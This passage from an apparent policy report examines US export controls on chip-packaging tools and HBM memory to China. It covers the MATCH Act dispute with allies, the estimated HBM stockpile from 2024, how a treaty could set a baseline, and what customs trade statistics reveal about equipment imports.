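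### Tools that also make ordinary chips

BIS has partly accepted the objection that a control can affect harmless factories. It dropped a cobalt deposition tool from its list for this reason in 2023, and it created 3B993 and 3B994 partly to spare older factories.

By that standard, grinders and saws are poor candidates for a China-wide licence requirement, because makers of phone, car and power chips all use them. A limit based on wafer thickness would not separate these buyers from HBM makers very well, since makers of flash memory and some power chips also thin wafers to below 100 micrometres. Officials would spend much of their time on applications from factories with no connection to AI.

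The objection is much weaker for thermocompression bonders designed for HBM, because only a few companies buy them, in small numbers. Hybrid bonders fall in between, since they also have uses outside HBM.

One possible reply is to control the shared tools only for certain buyers, as those two entries do. That would spare most car-chip factories, but regulators would again have to find out who the buyer is and what it makes.

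### Rival suppliers

If a country restricts its own toolmakers, their customers may buy from foreign toolmakers instead. The MATCH Act's supporters agree, and treat this as a reason to pass it. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, 2026) quotes Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who says that US controls have left foreign suppliers room to "free ride, backfill, or slow-roll their alignment". Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology recommends working with allies before imposing controls on them.

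To reassure American toolmakers, the June amendment also states that nothing in it directs the agencies to adopt unilateral controls that allies' rules do not match in practice.

Most of the companies that could lose bonder orders are not American. Suppose BIS put thermocompression bonders in 3B001, applied its rule on foreign-made tools to them and kept its present country exemptions. Hanmi would need a US licence to ship to China from South Korea, as would ASMPT from Singapore, but Besi could ship from the Netherlands and Shinkawa from Japan without one. Some Chinese orders would probably go to Besi and Shinkawa, although the buyer would have to qualify a different machine for its process. South Korea would therefore have good reason to object.

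For grinders, an American listing would achieve very little without Japan, because Disco and Tokyo Seimitsu could both use the exemption.

Allies that join would have to give up a large trade. In the same press release, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations ranks chip-making equipment first among Dutch exports to China, second among Japanese ones and third among American ones. A control limited to HBM bonders would affect only a small part of that trade, which may make it easier to agree on than the MATCH Act.

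### Lost sales and research budgets

Toolmakers pay for research largely out of sales, so losing Chinese customers could leave them with less to spend on the next generation of machines. Dutch and other European critics of the MATCH Act raise related concerns about the industry's strength. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) quotes the Dutch lawmaker Nicole Maes, who calls the bill "disastrous for ASML". It also reports that Zeiss, the German optics company that supplies ASML, warned that the measures would disproportionately burden European high-tech companies.

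The available estimates are for ASML and are mostly about lithography:

| Estimate | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| China's share of ASML's revenue in 2025 | Nearly a third | Stanciuc |
| China's share of ASML's net revenue, period not given | About a fifth | IO+ |
| ASML sales at risk from the bill | Up to $9 billion | IO+ |
| JP Morgan's cut to its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue | 10% | Darroch |

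The first two figures may refer to different periods. The second comes from *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) and the third from *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), both published by IO+, a Dutch technology news site. Investors were paying attention in early December because an important Senate committee chair had just backed a group of chip bills (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

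Darroch (2026), in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, reports the JP Morgan forecast, which assumes that Chinese demand for ASML's less advanced tools will disappear if the bill passes. If China would otherwise provide a fifth of ASML's revenue in 2028, a 10% cut in revenue would equal about half of its Chinese sales. If ASML kept spending the same share of revenue on research, its research budget would also be 10% smaller than planned. ASML could avoid that substantial reduction by accepting lower profits.

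Listings would affect packaging toolmakers differently. A listing of all grinders and saws would cover much of what Disco and Tokyo Seimitsu can sell to Chinese factories. Besi and ASMPT sell many die-attach machines for ordinary packages, so a listing limited to HBM bonders would put only part of their sales in China at risk.

Hanmi depends more on HBM, but it has other customers. Taiwan provided half of its sales in the first half of 2025, and China, South Korea and all other markets together made up the rest. At about 3 billion won per machine, 50 bonders (roughly the size of Micron's order that spring) would bring in 150 billion won, or about $100 million. Hanmi expects that demand could exceed supply from 2027. If that happens, it could sell bonders meant for China to other buyers, and a control would cost it little until the shortage ended.

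### Help for Chinese toolmakers

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster, according to Stanciuc. ASML has an obvious interest in this argument, but the mechanism is plausible. A Chinese memory maker that can buy a Hanmi bonder has little reason to risk its yield on an unproven local one, but if it cannot buy from Hanmi, it has to help the local company fix its machine.

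Developments in packaging only partly support Dassen. Chinese companies have brought out hybrid bonders, thinning machines and dicers while foreign versions could usually still enter China without a licence, so keeping these tools off the list did not prevent competition. Analysts attribute part of the move into packaging to controls on wafer fabrication tools, so controls on one kind of tool can also encourage work on another.

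The MATCH Act would address this by restricting Chinese toolmakers as well as chipmakers. The April bill's findings list AMEC, Naura, ACM Research, Kingsemi, Hwatsing and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment among the companies that warrant comprehensive controls. All six sell packaging tools, either directly or through subsidiaries. Both versions of the bill cover the plants of any toolmaker headquartered in China, so they would cover PrecisioNext without naming it.

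Whether this would hold back a Chinese bonder depends on which foreign parts it needs. The June version lists electrostatic chucks, light sources, radio-frequency generators, optics and lasers for the agencies to consider. Most of these matter more for etchers and scanners than for bonders. A thermocompression bonder needs optics to align the dies, but it also needs precise stages and fast heaters, which the amendment does not mention. The agencies could add them, or rely on the broader ban on supplying the plant.

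These measures would take time to work, and Chinese companies could keep using and studying any foreign machines they had already bought. The argument for listing a tool is therefore strongest while the Chinese substitute is poor. Substitutes for thermocompression bonders may still be poor, but those for polishers probably no longer are.

### Control over allied export law

The Dutch government's main objection is that the MATCH Act would let Washington decide what Dutch companies export. The government does not oppose all limits on sales to China, and has had its own controls on advanced equipment since 2023. It was already lobbying in June, when NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) reported Dutch ministers' second visit to Washington in a short period.

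That month the Netherlands also joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that coordinates chip and AI supply chains. Japan and South Korea are members too. Darroch reports that the Dutch government hoped joining would persuade Congress that further restrictions on ASML were unnecessary.

The dispute sharpened in November, when the Dutch foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill went "way too far". He said that if Congress passed it, "our message to the US administration will be to not enforce it" (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*).

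Four days later, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". He also said that European controls were effective and that there was no leakage, according to Xinhua, citing POLITICO.

If "leakage" means shipments that break the rules, Šefčovič's last claim could be true and Besi could still sell a hybrid bonder to a Chinese memory maker, because the Netherlands has announced no control on such machines. American critics mainly object to legal sales of this kind.

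The sponsors reply that allies would first get time to write their own rules. The United States could lift its controls on a country's equipment once that country had matched them. An ally could then choose whose officials issue the licences, but it would have much less choice about the policy, because its rules would need the same practical effect as the American ones.

The United States already applies its rules to many foreign-made tools, but exempts shipments from Japan and the Netherlands. The June amendment expressly allows the government to remove such exemptions. South Korea and Singapore have no general exemption, so for Hanmi and ASMPT the bill would extend an existing kind of control.

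Japan has similar interests at stake. According to IO+, the bill could affect Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron. Tokyo Electron gets 45% of its revenue from China. Canon's packaging steppers are on neither minimum list, but Canon could still lose the right to sell them to a restricted plant.

### The bill's status in December 2026

Congress moved the MATCH Act toward the annual defence bill in July, together with two bills on AI chips. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China objected to the move. An article posted that month by the Office of Senator Banks (2026) described significant tech industry opposition to all three bills.

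On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported attaching the three bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. In immediate response, Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress, and Sjoerdsma arranged two days of talks in Washington for 9 and 10 December. *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (The Hague Insider, 2026) called the trip a last-minute effort.

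Despite Scott's approval, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had said by 8 December that the MATCH Act was too broad, needed changes and might be delayed until 2027. He still expected enough support in Congress to keep restricting China's access to advanced chip technology.

House Republicans then published the defence bill. RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026) reported on 9 December that the bill would require officials to refuse licences for the most advanced chips for companies in China and several other countries. It would also cap shipments of certain chips to China at half the volume shipped to US customers. The article does not mention chip-making equipment. Congress had not yet voted on the bill, and it was still uncertain whether the MATCH Act would be part of it.

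## Chinese stockpiling of HBM and packaging tools

Chinese companies had months of warning before the United States restricted HBM in December 2024. By the most widely used estimate, they obtained 13 million stacks before the control took effect, enough for roughly a million of Huawei's AI chips after losses. There is much less evidence that they stockpiled bonders, grinders or other packaging tools.

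### The warnings in 2024

The first signs concerned chip technology in general. US officials held detailed talks with South Korea in March 2024 about tightening its export controls, Fortune (2024) reported that April. HBM came up in June, when a Bloomberg article, republished by SupplyChainBrain as *U.S. Weighs More Limits on China’s Access to Chips Needed for AI*, mentioned "early-stage conversations" about limiting HBM exports.

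By 31 July the plan was much more specific. *U.S. weighs new restrictions on China's access to AI memory chips* (2024) described a rule that would cover HBM2, newer generations and the tools to make them, and said it could come out as soon as late August. The rule took three months longer. On 27 November, Hawkins (2024) reported in *U.S. preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals* that new restrictions could arrive the following week. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the rule into effect on 2 December and required compliance by 31 December.

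Estimates of how much warning Chinese buyers had range from four to nine months, apparently because they count from different events. AI Frontiers gives nine months, which goes back to about the time of the talks with Seoul. IFP's *The H20 Problem* says the plans leaked nearly six months before the rule, which fits the June article. CSIS, quoted in the Tom's Hardware article *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, counts from a Bloomberg leak that it dates to August.

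The buying started before any of these articles about HBM, so the leaks cannot explain all of it. *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (Yang, Potkin and Freifeld, Reuters, 6 August 2024) reported that Chinese companies had been increasing their purchases since early that year. Huawei needed HBM for the chips it was already making, and Chinese companies had been through two rounds of US chip controls by then.

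The last month's delay was controversial from the start. In *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, a discussion recorded on the day of the rule, Schneider predicted that planes full of HBM would fly to China over the holidays. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis replied that the delay dealt with memory that Samsung had already made. Samsung would have struggled to sell its HBM2E elsewhere because Nvidia, Google and Amazon no longer wanted it.

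### Who bought the memory

Reuters' sources named Huawei, Baidu, Tencent and the chip design startup Haawking among the buyers, and said satellite manufacturers were buying HBM too. Most of the demand was for HBM2E, then two generations behind the newest product.

Samsung was the main seller. Micron had stopped selling HBM to China in 2023, and SK hynix was concentrating on newer generations for customers such as Nvidia. One source told Reuters that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024.

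Teardowns provide some physical evidence of stockpiling. The research firm TechInsights took apart several of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors and found older HBM from Samsung and SK hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The teardowns confirm who made the memory, but they can't show how much Huawei had or when it bought it. SK hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. If that is correct, its stacks must have come from older stock or through another buyer.

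### How many stacks China bought

The figure of 13 million stacks comes from SemiAnalysis, which cites only itself as the source. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, write that Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million stacks, including 7 million in the month between the rule's announcement and the compliance date. The remaining 1.6 million came from other suppliers and by other routes.

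The 7 million figure is the hardest to believe. Samsung would have had to ship about 240,000 stacks a day for 29 days, which it could probably have done only by emptying its warehouses. According to the same article, Samsung exported as much as it could "in that one quarter", so some of the 7 million may have left before December.

AI Frontiers reports that 6 million stacks were bought before the announcement and 7 million after it, all from Samsung. These add up to the same 13 million that SemiAnalysis estimated, so AI Frontiers is probably repeating that estimate. The research group Epoch AI also starts from 13 million, so all three publications may be relying on a single estimate.

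According to TrendForce, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, which CSIS published in March 2025, separately cites people who said Huawei's internal assessment was that it had enough HBM for a year's production. The assessment covers only Huawei, and it's hard to convert into HBM stacks without knowing how many chips Huawei planned to make.

Wang's *Export Controls and HBM* gives lower figures, putting China's share of Samsung's 2024 HBM revenue at 20% and Chinese chips' share of world HBM consumption at 1%. Even if Samsung had only a quarter of the HBM market, 20% of its HBM revenue would be 5% of the world total. The two figures are compatible if "consumption" means memory built into chips and Chinese companies stored most of the HBM they bought. Wang was also writing in December 2024, before anyone could have counted that month's shipments.

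### Converting the stockpile into AI chips

An Ascend 910C uses eight stacks of 16 gigabytes each, so 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million chips. Patel and colleagues use this figure, but it assumes that packaging never fails. CSIS's industry sources said that roughly 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. Other companies also bought some of the memory, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80%.

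| Assumption | Stacks available | Finished 910Cs |
|---|---:|---:|
| All stacks go into 910Cs, with no losses | 13 million | 1,625,000 |
| A quarter of packages fail, wasting all eight stacks | 13 million | 1,219,000 |
| The same losses, and Huawei has 80% of the stacks | 10.4 million | 975,000 |

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly the older 910B, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. A 910B uses four stacks. If all the chips other than those 910Cs were 910Bs, the two years' output contained about 7.9 million stacks, and Huawei would have needed 10.5 million, almost exactly its 80% share, to allow for packaging losses. Patel and colleagues' forecast that China would run short of HBM by the end of 2025 is therefore plausible on their own numbers, although some chips made in early 2024 probably used memory from before the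 stockpiling.

Bloomberg's figures suggest a later date. An article reproduced by IEEE ComSoc says Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, less than half the SemiAnalysis figure. Making that many would have used 3.2 million stacks, including losses, instead of 7 million. CSIS's "year's production" could mean either amount.

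Epoch AI expected the stock to last into 2026. It subtracted the memory needed for 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs from Huawei's 10.4 million stacks, assuming 80% of packages survived. This left 2.8 million stacks, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. The remainder is very sensitive to the assumptions. If Huawei had received 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, the same calculation would leave 1.5 million, enough for 150,000 910Cs.

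Epoch AI then added 150,000 chips, assuming that smuggled HBM had replaced some of the stockpile in 2025. That brought the total to 430,000 910Cs in 2026, out of an estimated 1.5 million Ascend chips of all kinds, half of which use slower memory instead of HBM.

### What was left in late 2026

Nobody has published a count of the remaining stacks. Epoch AI's model has Huawei using the last of them in 2026, and there were several signs of a shortage in the second half of the year:

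- The 910C had sold out in China by late August, according to Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*.
- Huawei raised the price of its newer Ascend 950DT card by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), and Cambricon and others also raised prices. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) cites Reuters for this.
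- Huawei asked some customers to find their own HBM. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, relays this from The Information, along with a Shenzhen broker's statement that an HBM3E unit now cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier.

The last two signs are weak evidence about how much of the old stockpile remains, because the 950DT cannot use it. Epoch AI says that even the smaller version of the 950DT needs four stacks of 24 gigabytes, whereas the stockpiled ones hold 16. Huawei could therefore urgently need new memory while still having unused HBM2E. The 910C does use the old stacks, so its selling out is better evidence that the stockpile is nearly gone, though strong demand could also explain the sellout.

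### Early purchases of tools

CXMT is the best-documented buyer of tools. Patel and colleagues write that it bought years' worth of tools in 2024, expecting to be put on the Entity List. AI Frontiers cites an analysis finding that CXMT probably has enough equipment to produce HBM through 2026 or 2027.

Neither account lists the machines, and most of them were probably for making DRAM wafers. Patel and colleagues also say that, as of September 2025, CXMT had not yet built up the tooling to convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, which would be odd if it had a large store of bonders and TSV etchers.

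In Schneider's discussion, Greg Allen of CSIS said Chinese customers had bought three to five years' worth of chip-making equipment, and that ASML reported they could not install it as fast as it arrived. ASML's machines at the time were for wafer fabrication, so his remarks don't show that anyone was storing grinders either.

Besi's sales do not suggest a Chinese rush to buy bonders in 2024. According to Epoch AI, the company repeatedly reported weak Chinese demand that year. China's share of its sales then rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter, and total orders for its hybrid bonders more than doubled in early 2026. Chinese companies may have been preparing for future controls or building more packaging lines. The sales figures are limited evidence because Besi also sells machines for ordinary packages and the figures do not include buyers' names.

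None of these accounts names a Chinese company that stockpiled grinders, saws or moulding presses. These tools stayed off the strict US list, so companies could keep ordering them and had less reason to stockpile.

Chinese companies had a stronger reason to stockpile TSV etchers. Patel and colleagues describe a pattern in which Japan matches US controls about six months late, or never, and Chinese companies place rush orders with Japanese toolmakers in the meantime. Japan's delay in controlling TSV etchers fits this pattern, but no published account shows who bought them during the delay or how many were sold.

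Patel and colleagues think lacking the newest bonders would not hold CXMT back much, because it could run older ones more slowly at little extra cost. The paper describes Hanmi's bonders for HBM3 as "restricted", although BIS has not put them on its strict list. Patel and colleagues may have meant the end-use rules or Hanmi's reported halt in sales.

### Why a treaty needs a baseline

A treaty that counted only new production and shipments would miss whatever its members already held. If it had begun counting HBM in China on 1 January 2025, it could have missed up to 13 million stacks, less whatever Huawei and others had already used. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make only about 2 million stacks in 2026. For the first few years, the existing stockpile could matter more than Chinese production.

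AI Frontiers recommends issuing future export controls with as little notice as possible, even if allies have not fully agreed to them. This would reduce stockpiling, but the allies might refuse to match the controls, and their companies could supply the same goods. Treaty negotiators could not keep their plans secret, since governments need time to negotiate and ratify an agreement. The MATCH Act's deadlines for allies would also give Chinese companies months to place orders.

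A treaty would work better if reporting started before any limits took effect. Manufacturers would report every shipment of HBM from the day governments signed, or earlier if they agreed to it during the talks. Buyers could still rush to order, but their purchases would be counted. Reports from SK hynix, Samsung and Micron would cover most of the trade. Even 30 days' notice of the limits looks too long if Samsung really shipped 7 million stacks in December 2024. Governments could let companies complete contracts signed before a set date and stop other sales immediately.

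Each member would also have to declare what it held on the first day. A useful declaration would give the number, generation, capacity and location of the stacks. It would have to cover distributors and packaging companies as well as chip designers, since Patel and colleagues say some of Samsung's customers passed their stacks on to Huawei. For tools, it would have to include machines still in crates, which an inspector walking through a factory would not see.

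Inspectors could then check the declaration against later use:

opening stock + stacks received or made − stacks in finished chips − stacks scrapped or sent elsewhere = stacks that should remain

Packaging losses are the weak point in accounting for HBM stacks. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's finished chips contain about 6.1 million stacks. If 80% of packages survive, Huawei has lost another 1.5 million stacks, and if 75% survive, it has lost 2 million. A company producing that many chips could therefore hide half a million stacks, enough for about 50,000 910Cs, by reporting a 75% yield when the true yield was 80%. Requiring companies to keep failed packages for inspection would make this much harder.

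How the treaty uses the baseline also affects whether members declare honestly. If countries could keep whatever they declared, or received future quotas in proportion to it, they would have a reason to buy more beforehand and to overstate their holdings. If they had to give up declared stock, they would have a reason to hide it. Quotas could instead be based on average purchases from before the negotiations became public. The reference period would have to end well before the first leak, because Chinese companies were already buying extra HBM in early 2024.

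## What trade statistics show about packaging equipment sold to China

Trade statistics are too coarse to show how many unlisted packaging tools China has imported. Customs offices record most machines that cross a border, but under codes that governments designed mainly for charging duty. These codes group HBM bonders with mask-repair tools, and HBM with every other memory chip.

### Customs codes for packaging tools and HBM

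Nearly all countries use the Harmonized System, a common list of goods with six-digit codes that each country can extend. Heading 8486 covers machines used solely or principally to make wafers, chips and flat-panel displays. The table shows which codes probably cover packaging items.

| Code | Main contents | Packaging items | Other goods in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8486.10 | Machines for making crystal ingots and wafers | Possibly some grinders and polishers | Crystal growers, some solar equipment |
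| 8486.20 | Machines for making chips | TSV etchers, dicing saws, copper platers | Lithography scanners and most other wafer fabrication tools |
| 8486.40 | Machines for assembling chips | Bonders, moulding presses | Mask-making tools, wafer-handling machines |
| 8486.90 | Parts | Spare parts for any of these tools | Parts for flat-panel equipment |
| 9030.82 | Electrical testers | Memory testers | Testers for other chips |
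| 9031.41 | Optical inspection tools | Tools for inspecting wafers and dies | Mask inspection tools |
| 8542.32 | Memory chips | HBM stacks | Ordinary DRAM, flash memory |

The wording of code 8486.40, reproduced in the UN Statistics Division's *HS, 2017*, covers a mixture of equipment. Longer national codes separate the types only slightly better. A Southeast Asian code on the Myanmar Trade Portal combines die attach machines, wire bonders and encapsulation equipment with machines for moving and storing wafers. China has a code for "other" assembly and packaging equipment, 8486.40.29, according to the tariff website Treayo. That code probably includes thermocompression bonders and any other packaging machine without its own code.

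The boundary between 8486.20 and 8486.40 also differs from the one between front-end and back-end work. In *The tariff classification of an automatic dicing saw from Japan* (2026), U.S. Customs and Border Protection ruled on a saw that the importer's broker wanted classified as assembly equipment because dicing is a back-end step. The agency put it in 8486.20, which also covers lithography scanners. It reasoned that cutting completes the fabrication of the wafer and comes before die bonding and encapsulation.

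By the same reasoning, TSV platers and reveal etchers should also fall under 8486.20, since factories use them before cutting the wafer. The ruling binds only US customs, but a total for packaging equipment based only on 8486.40 probably leaves out most of the tools that thin and cut wafers.

HBM is even harder to find in trade statistics. A monthly monitor of China's chip trade from the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing puts all memory, including HBM, under customs code 8542.32. Once a packaging company has joined HBM stacks to a processor, the finished chip would normally count as a processor.

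The value of memory trade is also an unreliable measure of quantity. China's memory exports were worth $19.1 billion in March 2026, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to the university's 2026 monitor. An analyst in Xinhua's *China's foreign trade growth picks up pace on stellar imports* (2026) attributes part of the growth in China's electronics exports to rising prices for chips and other components.

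Even a very large purchase of HBM could be hard to see in trade statistics. If Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in December 2024, as SemiAnalysis estimates, and charged an assumed $200 each, they were worth $1.4 billion. China's chip imports averaged about $33 billion a month in the first seven months of 2025. An increase that size might show up in South Korea's memory exports, but a rush to buy ordinary DRAM would look the same.

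### China's equipment imports since 2021

The longest yearly series here comes from the US think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator. *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* (David and Stewart, 2024) combined codes 8486.10, 8486.20, 8486.40 and 8486.90 with the two codes for testing and inspection. The later figures are from Silverado's 2025 report of the same title and its *China's Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026).

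| Year | China's imports ($ billion) | New or revised tool controls taking effect |
|---|---:|---|
| 2021 | 38.6 | – |
| 2022 | 35.0 | US, October |
| 2023 | 42.5 | Japan, July; Netherlands, September; US, November |
| 2024 | 49.2 | Japan and the Netherlands, September; US, December |
| 2025 | 51.1 | Netherlands, April; Japan, May |

Imports fell in 2022, when the first US rule covered only the last months of the year, and then rose for three years as governments added more controls. This doesn't mean the controls failed, because most equipment stayed legal to sell, China was building many plants for older kinds of chip, and some buyers were ordering ahead of new rules. David and Stewart found that imports were weak in the first half of 2023 and much stronger in the second, and that lithography machines accounted for most of the year's growth.

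Toolmakers' reports give a similar total. *2025年の世界半導体製造装置販売額は前年比15％増の1,351億ドル* (2026), from the Japanese equipment industry association SEAJ, puts sales to China at $49.6 billion in 2024 and $49.3 billion in 2025. The customs data show 4% growth over the same period, so it is uncertain whether China's purchases of foreign tools grew in 2025.

Monthly figures vary widely, and a few expensive machines arriving late can change them substantially. *China Semicap Imports Tracker* (2025), a Bank of America report based on Chinese customs data, puts China's imports of chipmaking equipment at $7.1 billion for September 2025, up 42% on a year earlier. The bank's October report gives $4.6 billion, down 36% in one month.

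China Daily (2026) reports that Beijing Customs recorded $3.5 billion of chip-making equipment imports from January to June 2026, up 124.7% in yuan terms. One or two new plants could account for much of the increase in a single city, so the figure is a poor guide to the national total.

Japan has been the largest supplier throughout, providing between $9.5 billion and $11.1 billion a year from 2021 to 2023. TrendForce's *China's 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025) gives $14.3 billion for 2024 and $6.4 billion for the first half of 2025.

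Direct imports from the United States have fallen while those from Southeast Asia have grown. Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* gives these figures for 2025:

- $5.7 billion from Singapore, up more than 17%;
- $3.4 billion from Malaysia, more than double the 2024 figure;
- about $2 billion from the United States, down more than 34%.

These figures differ from Silverado's, although both are based on the same customs records. Nikkei Asia calls Singapore's $5.7 billion a record, but David and Stewart counted $6.9 billion from Singapore in 2023. Silverado also puts the US share of 2025 imports at 9%, or about $4.6 billion, more than twice Nikkei Asia's figure. Nikkei Asia probably left out parts and inspection equipment, both of which the United States sells to China in large amounts.

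### Testing for a shift to unlisted tools

If a control on some tools led Chinese companies to buy more of the tools it left out, imports of unlisted tools should grow faster than imports of licensed ones after the rule. They may already have been growing faster, so the earlier difference has to come off:

shift = (unlisted growth − licensed growth, after) − (unlisted growth − licensed growth, before)

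The October 2022 rule provides a rough test of whether buyers moved towards unlisted tools. Yuan's *China's imports of chip making equipment drop by 36.8% in value* gives Chinese customs figures for November 2022, the first full month after the rule, and for the year to date. The figures separate machines for making chips, which include the tools BIS had just listed, from all other semiconductor equipment.

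| Change in import value from a year earlier | January–October 2022 | November 2022 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Machines for making chips | −4% | −30% |
| All other semiconductor equipment | −14% | −48% |
| Difference | −10 points | −18 points |

The shift is −18 − (−10), or −8 percentage points. The mostly unlisted equipment did worse, so there was no sign of a move towards it. But the evidence is weak because it comes from one month, when demand for electronics was falling sharply, and "all other equipment" covers much more than packaging tools. Most chipmaking machines were also still legal to sell.

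For the December 2024 controls, the natural comparison is between trade code 8486.40, which covers bonders, and 8486.20, which covers TSV etchers. *848640 (Harmonized System 2007 for 6-digit)*, a page on the trade-data website OEC, puts China's imports of assembly, mask and handling machines at $3.34 billion in 2023, the latest year it lists. This figure can serve as a benchmark, but it predates the controls and can't show their effect. China's total equipment imports grew by 20% from 2023 to 2025. If imports under 8486.40 had grown at the same rate, they would have reached about $4.0 billion in 2025.

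If the true figure were $4.4 billion, the extra $400 million could represent 200 thermocompression bonders for HBM, at roughly $2 million each. It could equally be a larger number of wire bonders for car chips, or wafer-handling machines for new factories. Even an order of 50 HBM bonders, about the size of Micron's in spring 2025, would be 3% of the trade code's 2023 total.

China's imports of assembly machines could also grow faster than its imports of front-end tools for reasons unrelated to the export controls. Worldwide sales of packaging equipment were already growing at double-digit rates in early 2025, which SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association, attributed partly to advanced packaging. US rules did not restrict South Korea's imports of assembly machines, so comparing them with China's would help test this. If both countries' imports rose at the same rate, demand for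 HBM would explain the growth better than a gap in the controls.

Stockpiling would also distort the result. Chinese companies that bought front-end tools early in 2024 would need fewer in 2025, so assembly machines would appear to gain relative to front-end tools even if buyers had not changed their plans. If controls push Chinese chipmakers towards local tools, as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues, front-end imports would fall without any rise in purchases of foreign packaging tools.

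December 2024 is the right dividing line for American etchers but not for Japanese ones, because Japan's controls on TSV etchers took effect only in May 2025. A better test would use monthly data for each supplier and China's own customs code for dry plasma etchers. Even that code covers both TSV etchers and machines for etching transistors, so sales of transistor etchers could easily mask a fall in TSV etcher sales.

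### Exporters' records compared with China's

Every international sale should appear twice in the world's trade statistics, as an export from one country and an import into another. David and Stewart compared the two sets of records for 2023. The worldwide totals almost match, with $42.3 billion of reported exports to China and $42.5 billion of reported Chinese imports, but the two sets differ widely at the level of individual countries.

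| Supplier, 2023 | Imports China reported ($ billion) | Exports to China the supplier reported ($ billion) | Exports minus imports |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Japan | 11.1 | 11.1 | 0.0 |
| Netherlands | 7.5 | 6.8 | −0.7 |
| Singapore | 6.9 | 9.0 | +2.1 |
| United States | 5.9 | 5.3 | −0.6 |
| Malaysia | 2.0 | 0.7 | −1.3 |

Singapore reported exporting $2.1 billion more to China than China reported importing from Singapore. David and Stewart think re-exports are the likely reason. Importing countries usually record where a machine was made, while exporting countries record where it is going. If a toolmaker builds an etcher in Malaysia and ships it to China through a warehouse in Singapore, Malaysia may record an export to Singapore, and Singapore an export to China, but China records an import from Malaysia.

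This would also explain why Malaysia's figure is too low. Combining the two countries' figures reduces the difference from $2.1 billion to $0.8 billion. American, Japanese or European machines passing through Singapore could account for the rest.

Hong Kong reported $2.4 billion of exports to China in the same year, far more than China reported importing from there. Hong Kong makes hardly any of this equipment, so nearly all of it was probably passing through. Freight and insurance can explain smaller gaps, because importers usually include them in the value and exporters leave them out.

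Neither record shows the toolmaker's nationality. The three largest American toolmakers earned nearly $19 billion in China in fiscal 2025, according to Nikkei Asia, far more than the roughly $2 billion of direct imports from the United States, partly because they build many of their machines in Singapore and Malaysia. Packaging tools have a similar problem. Singapore was the largest exporter in 8486.40 in 2023, with $3.16 billion in worldwide sales, and Malaysia was fifth. A hybrid bonder from Besi's Malaysian factory would normally count as Malaysian, not Dutch.

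### Tracking individual machines

Ordinary trade statistics don't show a machine's model, buyer or purpose. The dicing saw in the US ruling was for Samsung Medison, which makes medical ultrasound equipment, but its tariff code would have been the same if an HBM plant had ordered it. TrendForce's *Memory Boom in China Reportedly Spurs Opportunities for Korean Makers Hanmi, SEMES* (2025) relayed a report that Hanmi had supplied Chinese customers with thermocompression bonders in 2024, but nobody could have checked this using the public totals for 8486.40.

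Import statistics also don't show how many machines are in service. A factory may have scrapped a bonder it imported in 2021, sold it to another company or never installed it. A machine sent abroad for repair can be counted as an import again when it returns. The statistics also exclude bonders made in China and sold to Chinese factories.

Average prices can roughly indicate the type of machine imported. In November 2022 China imported 1,191 machines for making chips at an average of $1.1 million each, while other semiconductor equipment averaged about $140,000. China's trade data for the code covering other packaging equipment include the number of machines and their weight, so a jump in the average price of Korean imports in that category might point to HBM bonders, though it would not identify the buyer.

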